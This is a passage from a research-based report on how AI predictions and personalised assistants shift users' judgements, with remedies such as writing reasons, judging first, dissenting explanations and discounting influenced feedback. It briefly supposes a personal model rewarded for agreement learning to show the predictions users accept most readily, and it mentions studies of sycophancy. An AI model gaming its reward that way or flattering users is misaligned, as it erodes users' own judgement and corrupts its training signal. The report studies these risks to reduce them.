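In Google DeepMind's trial, the personalised versions could give different advice from the control version. *Annie, Are You Okay?* kept the recommendation and evidence the same and varied only the presentation. Its 240 participants ranked three anonymous drug companies as investments, discussed them with an assistant based on GPT‑5.4, and ranked them again.

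The researchers assigned the assistant a ranking to argue for in advance, rotating through all six possible orders. Movement towards the assigned ranking is therefore a sign of influence rather than accurate prediction, as with the altered film ratings described earlier.

The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation independently, each for half of the participants. One matched the assistant's style to the participant's personality, for instance by using more exclamation marks with extraverts. The other tied the arguments to the participant's values and to circumstances such as their job, income and age.

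| | Changed their ranking | Average movement towards the assistant's ranking (maximum 4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Without personal context** | 35.0% | 0.98 |
| **With personal context** | 59.2% | 1.48 |
| **Without personal style** | 40.8% | 1.25 |
| **With personal style** | 53.3% | 1.22 |

Personal context roughly doubled the odds that people moved their rankings further towards the assistant's (odds ratio 2.04, confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Personal style had no detectable effect on that movement, and its effect on whether people changed their rankings at all was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

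Some of the extra changes may have come from participants reconsidering their rankings as well as deferring to the assistant. Personal context increased the total distance that rankings moved by 0.70, but increased movement towards the assistant by only 0.50. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and those ratings moved towards the assistant's view by about the same amount with and without personal context (27.6 and 27.4 points). Personal context clearly affected rankings, but it may not have affected how people would invest.

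Participants who received personalised arguments felt more influenced, but they did not rate the assistant as significantly more correct, trustworthy or intelligent. Similarly, in the baseball experiment, customising a forecaster raised agreement with it without raising expectations of its accuracy. A company that monitored only users' opinions of its assistant could miss a change in how much they followed it.

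The companies had no correct order, so none of this shows over-reliance in the sense of users accepting wrong answers. Users who changed their ranking did depart from their own unaided judgement, though their first ranking may have been hasty. The experiment lasted for a single conversation, so it can't show whether the influence of personal arguments grows or wears off.

### Did any of these systems learn from one person's ratings?

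None of these systems was retrained on one user's ratings. OpenAI changed GPT‑4o's weights for everybody, using pooled feedback. The other experiments changed only the text given to the model, not its weights. So none of this evidence can show what would happen if an assistant learned repeatedly from one user's approval.

A chat assistant that adapts to one user is technically possible. *Tailored to you* describes 2026 work by Kirk and colleagues on language models fine-tuned on users' preference data. People preferred these models' answers to those of a non-personalised model and to those of models given user information in their instructions. That result gives developers a commercial reason to build such systems. But people may prefer an answer because it suits their needs or because it agrees with them, and their preference doesn't show how much the answer would change their minds.

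To observe the full loop, researchers would also have to measure how the model and the user respond to each other at the same time. Jain, Park and colleagues measured how models responded to users, while *Annie, Are You Okay?* measured how users responded to a model whose position was fixed. Koyuturk and colleagues observed both, but did not control how often the assistant repeated a user's errors. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an experiment under way at MIT that will set assistants to different levels of sycophancy and measure how far people's opinions shift. The experiment could show whether people give more weight to an adviser that agrees with them, but its published description does not mention an assistant that retrains on their reactions.

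## What reduces the influence of a visible prediction?

A designer can make users less likely to adopt a prediction, or make the model learn less from ratings that its predictions may have influenced. Most experiments with real users have tried to change what users do. The tweet experiment suggested one simple remedy, having people write down their reasons.

### Did writing reasons protect people?

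Many participants explained more than the three judgements required in each feed. Across the hidden and visible feeds, they gave reasons for 608 of their 2,600 judgements, about 12 per person. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the explained judgements with the rest in an exploratory analysis.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for agreement | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained judgements in the visible feed, compared with all judgements in the hidden feed | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |
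| Explained compared with unexplained, visible feed | 0.54 | 0.38 to 0.75 |
| Explained compared with unexplained, hidden feed | 1.16 | 0.84 to 1.59 |

When participants gave a reason, they agreed with visible predictions about as often as with hidden ones. The predictions may still have had some influence, because the interval for the odds ratio reaches 1.43 and the odds ratio for all judgements was only 1.60.

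The odds ratios and the overall agreement rates give rough percentages for each group.

| | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions hidden** | 68% | 65% |
| **Predictions visible** | 65% | 78% |

On these estimates, the predictions influenced only the unexplained judgements. Agreement on those rose by about 13 points, which implies a net switch rate of about 36%.

However, participants chose which tweets to explain. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues offer two interpretations and think both may be true. Having to give a reason may make people reconsider before accepting a prediction. People may also have explained the judgements they were surest of, which the predictions would not have swayed anyway.

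The researchers tested whether giving reasons changes people's minds by looking for answers that participants had altered. The odds of an altered answer were 1.95 times as high when the participant gave a reason (1.20 to 3.15). This supports the idea that explaining makes people reconsider, but participants altered their answers only 100 times in total. By a rough calculation, they altered 6% of the judgements they explained and 3% of the others, which amounts to about 17 extra alterations across both feeds. In the visible feed, participants agreed with the prediction in about 37 fewer of the explained judgements than they would have if they had agreed as often as when they gave no reason. Recorded changes of mind can't account for that shortfall, even if all 17 extra alterations happened in the visible feed and moved away from the prediction.

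People may also have reconsidered before they clicked anything, which would leave no record. The analysis did not account for whether the reason came before or after the change, and there were too few changes to analyse the two feeds separately.

The researchers used the confidence ratings to check whether people gave reasons for judgements they were already sure of. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of giving a reason by 1.31 (1.17 to 1.45). People therefore tended to explain the judgements they were more confident in, but the researchers note that writing a reason may itself have made them more confident.

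This tendency seems too weak to explain the whole pattern. If we assume that confidence ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, they would average only about 0.3 points higher for explained judgements. A difference that small is unlikely to cut the switch rate from about a third to zero.

It's also possible that disagreeing with the AI prompted people to explain themselves, in which case writing reasons didn't reduce the prediction's influence. In the visible feed, participants could see when their answer contradicted the prediction and may have felt they had to defend it. By the same estimates, they explained about 32% of the judgements that contradicted a visible prediction and 20% of those that matched one. In the hidden feed, they couldn't tell whether their answer matched the prediction, and the researchers found no significant link between reasons and agreement.

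A researcher could separate these explanations by choosing at random which tweets need a reason and telling participants before they judge.

Even if writing a reason reduces a prediction's influence, users won't write one for every post in a feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues expect users of a real system to correct mostly glaring errors. Those users would already disagree with the prediction, so asking them for a reason would achieve little. The researchers suggest occasionally asking users to justify agreeing or disagreeing, in the hope that the prospect of being asked keeps them alert, but they did not test this.

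### Making people accountable

People who expect to justify a decision may take more care over it. Researchers in aviation tested this idea as a remedy for automation bias, which can be severe. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which students used a simplified flight simulator with an automated aid. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Six of the aid's instructions contradicted the other instruments, and the students followed an average of 3.9 of them. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

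The students thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, below its actual rate of 94%. Telling people that a model makes mistakes may therefore do little to stop them following it.

The evidence on whether accountability helps is mixed. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability can improve performance. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect on performance when they made some professional pilots accountable in simulated flights. They found differences only when they compared pilots by how accountable the pilots said they felt.

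*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes a similar pattern among students and commercial pilots. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. As with the written reasons, this doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the difference. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case telling a careless person that they are accountable might not change much.

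Pilots can also be held to a standard everyone accepts, such as a gauge reading. The user of a personal model would have to justify an opinion, and might give the answer that is easiest to defend instead of the one they believe.

### Judging first and waiting

Doctors sometimes use checklists and compulsory pauses to interrupt snap decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such measures cognitive forcing functions and tested three of them with 199 crowd workers. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them.

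Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with or without a note of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The rest used one of three designs:

- They made their own decision, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

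These designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions where they would have decided better alone.

The main drawback was that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and found them harder to use. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more than those who don't. Waiting 30 seconds for each of the 26 tweets in a feed would also add 13 minutes.

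Having users judge before they see the prediction suits a personal model particularly well. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues avoided this because they expected people to stick to their first answer, but a designer who wants to reduce the model's influence would welcome that. The program can also train on the first answer, so it learns from unaided ratings even if the user changes their answer after seeing the prediction.

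A prediction that appears only after the user has decided can't save them the effort of deciding. Judging first also doesn't stop people from absorbing a model's bias over time. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered before seeing the model's prediction, yet these initial answers still became more biased.

### Showing the case for the other answer

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tried giving people an argument against the AI's prediction as well as one for it. Their 178 participants read 20 hotel reviews and decided which were genuine. All saw the same predictions, eight of which were wrong. One group also saw the words that had led the model to its prediction. Another saw those words, then a second model's opposite prediction and the words that had led to it.

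People who saw the opposing case agreed with significantly fewer wrong predictions (p < 0.001). Extra reading alone doesn't explain this, because a group that saw evidence for and against from a single model agreed with wrong predictions significantly more often than the group that saw two models disagree (p = 0.009).

Accuracy did not change significantly. Reingold and colleagues infer that people had not simply started to reject good predictions along with bad ones, since that should have lowered their accuracy. But the drop would have been small. If agreement fell by 20 percentage points on every review, participants would gain 1.6 correct answers on the eight reviews the model got wrong and lose 2.4 on the twelve it got right. Their accuracy would fall by four percentage points, which could easily go undetected with about 45 people per group.

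A later comparison with 45 people who had no AI suggests that the opposing case mostly cancelled the model's influence. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.12 for people working alone and 0.34 for those who saw one explanation. The group with the opposing case was close to the people working alone, and its answers differed significantly from theirs on only one of the 20 reviews. This group also reported the least trust in the AI's suggestions.

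Cancelling the model's influence makes more sense for a personal model, which is meant to learn the user's own judgments, than for a diagnostic aid, whose good advice would be lost. Ruth's program could train two different classifiers on her ratings and show both predictions when they differ, which would also warn her that the filter's prediction is uncertain.

The two models in the experiment disagreed on only 10% of reviews, so the researchers looked for ways to produce an opposing prediction on demand. When they retrained a model on 320 reviews plus the review in question with the opposite label, it gave the opposite prediction 91% of the time and was still 84% accurate overall. But if every post came with an opposing case, Ruth would no longer learn which predictions were doubtful.

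### Giving less advice to people who follow it too readily

Some people need more protection than others. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) identified them with probe questions, which the AI deliberately answered incorrectly. Participants played a doctor who had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as possible by solving logic puzzles. After two well-chosen probes, the researchers could predict with over 90% accuracy whether a participant would be in the half who followed wrong advice more often.

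In a second experiment, the program used two probes and then adapted to each person. It could show the AI's answer at once, show it after the participant had decided, or withhold it. For example, it withheld uncertain advice from people who tended to over-rely on the AI. Adapting made those people more accurate than the fixed approaches did, while everyone else did about equally well under all of them. On average, participants also answered at least as quickly as they did with the alternatives.

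The probes need questions whose answers the designer knows. Ruth's program would have to show her posts that she had already rated without a prediction, this time with the label reversed. She might remember the posts, and might object to being misled on purpose. Withholding uncertain predictions would be easier. The tweet model erred more often where people were unsure, so if it was also uncertain about those posts, hiding its predictions for them would remove many of the occasions for switching.

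Harvard's engineering school describes a later system by Buçinca, Gajos and Malaya that learns when to help. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to favour those that earn a reward. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people chose exercise programmes for fictional patients. For each decision, the system could give a full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold its answer. When the researchers trained it to maximise accuracy, people made significantly more accurate decisions than with a system that always gave a recommendation and an explanation.

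If a personal model were rewarded for agreeing with the user's submitted ratings, it could gain more reward by showing the predictions that the user accepts most readily. It would be safer to reward the model for matching the user's unaided judgement, which it can learn only by hiding some predictions.

### Hiding one prediction in ten

Suppose Ruth's filter hides its prediction on a random tenth of posts but still records it. After she has rated 1,000 posts, the program compares the posts where the prediction was hidden with those where it was shown.

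| | Predictions hidden | Predictions visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Posts rated** | 100 | 900 |
| **Agreements** | 70 | 702 |
| **Agreement rate** | 70% | 78% |

The filter predicts Ruth's unaided judgement 70% of the time, so the 78% on visible posts overstates how well it knows her. The switch rate follows as before:

s = (0.78 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.27

This comparison is fairer than the one in the tweet experiment because hidden and visible posts are mixed throughout, so Ruth is equally tired for both and the same versions of the model predict both.

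The weakness is the small hidden sample. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 900) ≈ 0.048

so the 95% confidence interval for the eight-point difference runs from about −1 to 17 points. After 1,000 ratings, the program still can't rule out that its predictions have no influence on Ruth. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, it would need about 2,800 ratings. If it hid half of its predictions, about 940 would do, but Ruth would lose much of the benefit of having a filter.

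A company could instead pool the results from many users. With 100 ratings from each of 100 people, the interval would narrow to between 5 and 11 points, or a switch rate of roughly 17% to 37%. That range would be for the average user, and Ruth might be much easier or harder to sway.

The program would also have to ask for ratings in the same way for both sets. If Ruth rates visible posts only when she spots a mistake, her agreement rate on them will be far too low and the influence will seem smaller than it is.

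Hiding some predictions also weakens the feedback loop a little. In the two-equation model, if the filter hides a share h of its predictions and learns from the average rating, the effective weight of the prediction falls from s to (1 − h)s. Hiding a tenth of them lowers a weight of 0.27 only to 0.24, but a weight of 0.9 to 0.81. In the second case, a wrong prediction loses nine-tenths of its error in 11 rounds instead of 22.

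A classifier that always outputs the more common label needs more weight on the hidden ratings. If Ruth switches on 90% of the visible posts in some group, 81% of all her labels in that group will repeat the filter's mistake. The filter would correct itself only if each hidden rating counted more than seven times as much as a visible one.

Comparing the ratings Ruth gives when predictions are hidden with those she gives when they are visible reveals only the immediate effect of seeing a prediction. If months of predictions have shifted her opinion, her ratings with predictions hidden will have shifted too, so the comparison won't show that change.

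### Discounting ratings that the model may have swayed

The program can correct for a visible prediction's influence in training only if it stores, with each rating, whether Ruth could see a prediction and what it was. This information is very easy to record at the time but hard to reconstruct later.

Out of every 100 visible predictions in the example, Ruth agrees with 78. She would have agreed with 70 of those anyway, and she switched to the filter's label on the other eight. An agreement therefore reflects her own view about 90% of the time (70/78). If seeing a prediction never makes her switch to the opposite label, her disagreements always reflect her own view. The program could count each visible agreement as 90% of a vote for the label she gave and 10% of a vote for the other label, and count disagreements in full. Ignoring the agreements would be a mistake, because the model would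 then learn only from the posts it had got wrong.

The 90% is an average, and Ruth probably switches more often on posts she is unsure about. A better correction would allow for that, but it would require many more hidden ratings.

*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) tested a correction like this with real users. The researchers' program predicted the star ratings of kitchen products from the words in customer reviews. It had only 500 reviews to learn from, so the researchers asked people how likely each of 70 keywords was to be relevant. Participants answered by moving a slider, which started at the program's own estimate for 22 people and at zero for 23 others.

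If people adjust the program's estimate and hand it back, the program counts its own evidence twice. Daee and colleagues assumed that users combine the displayed estimate with their own knowledge by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability. The program can then recover the user's contribution by division:

odds from the user's own knowledge = odds the user reports ÷ odds on display

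Suppose the slider starts at 80% (odds of 4 to 1) and the user moves it to 90% (odds of 9 to 1). Dividing the new odds by the old gives the user's contribution, odds of 2.25 to 1, which is equivalent to a probability of 69%. A user who confirms 80% contributes nothing new.

| | Average squared error on new reviews |
|---|---|
| **No user feedback** | 1.835 |
| **Feedback from sliders that started at zero** | 1.749 |
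| **Feedback from sliders that started at the program's estimate** | 1.744 |
| **The same feedback after correction** | 1.705 |

The correction improved the predictions for all 22 people, and it helped more on average for the 12 who said they had considered the program's estimates.

The correction may have gone too far, however. Answers correlated with the estimates at 0.46 among people who saw them and 0.33 among people who didn't. After correction, the figure was −0.02. Some agreement is genuine, since anyone might know without seeing an estimate that "disappointed" is a useful word in a review, and the correction seems to have removed that agreement too. Part of the benefit may also have come simply from giving the feedback less weight, which the experiment did not test separately.

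The users in this study gave feedback only once, on a question whose answers could be judged against an outside standard. The result therefore shows that discounting can improve a model trained on real people's feedback, but it doesn't show that discounting would keep a personal model faithful to its user over many retrainings.

Work on repeated loops has so far relied on simulation. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model responds when the same evidence reappears in summaries and quotations. A model that treats each repetition as new evidence becomes steadily more confident without learning anything new. The researchers trained two small models on invented cases in which each report was labelled as a new observation or a repeat of an old one. The models learned the right probabilities, and they also learned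 to update their answers after new evidence but not after a repetition.

When one of the models, Qwen3-4B, had learned only the right probabilities, eight repetitions moved it by an average of 1.01 on the log-odds scale, enough to take it from 50% to 73% or 27%. With the additional training, it moved by 0.09, enough to take it from 50% only to 52% or 48%. It still updated on new observations about as accurately as before, so it had not just stopped responding to reports. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which trained on 13 versions of each case instead of seven.

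Huang and colleagues then simulated a loop in which people repeated a model's claims more often when it was more confident. The additional training reduced the drift here too, but the simulation had no human participants. A fixed formula set how much the simulated people trusted the model and how many reports they passed on.

The method also relies on correct labels. Ruth's filter has a complete record of which predictions it has shown her, so it could label her ratings accurately. This would be harder for a chat assistant, because a user may repeat something it said weeks earlier as their own opinion, with no record of where the idea came from.
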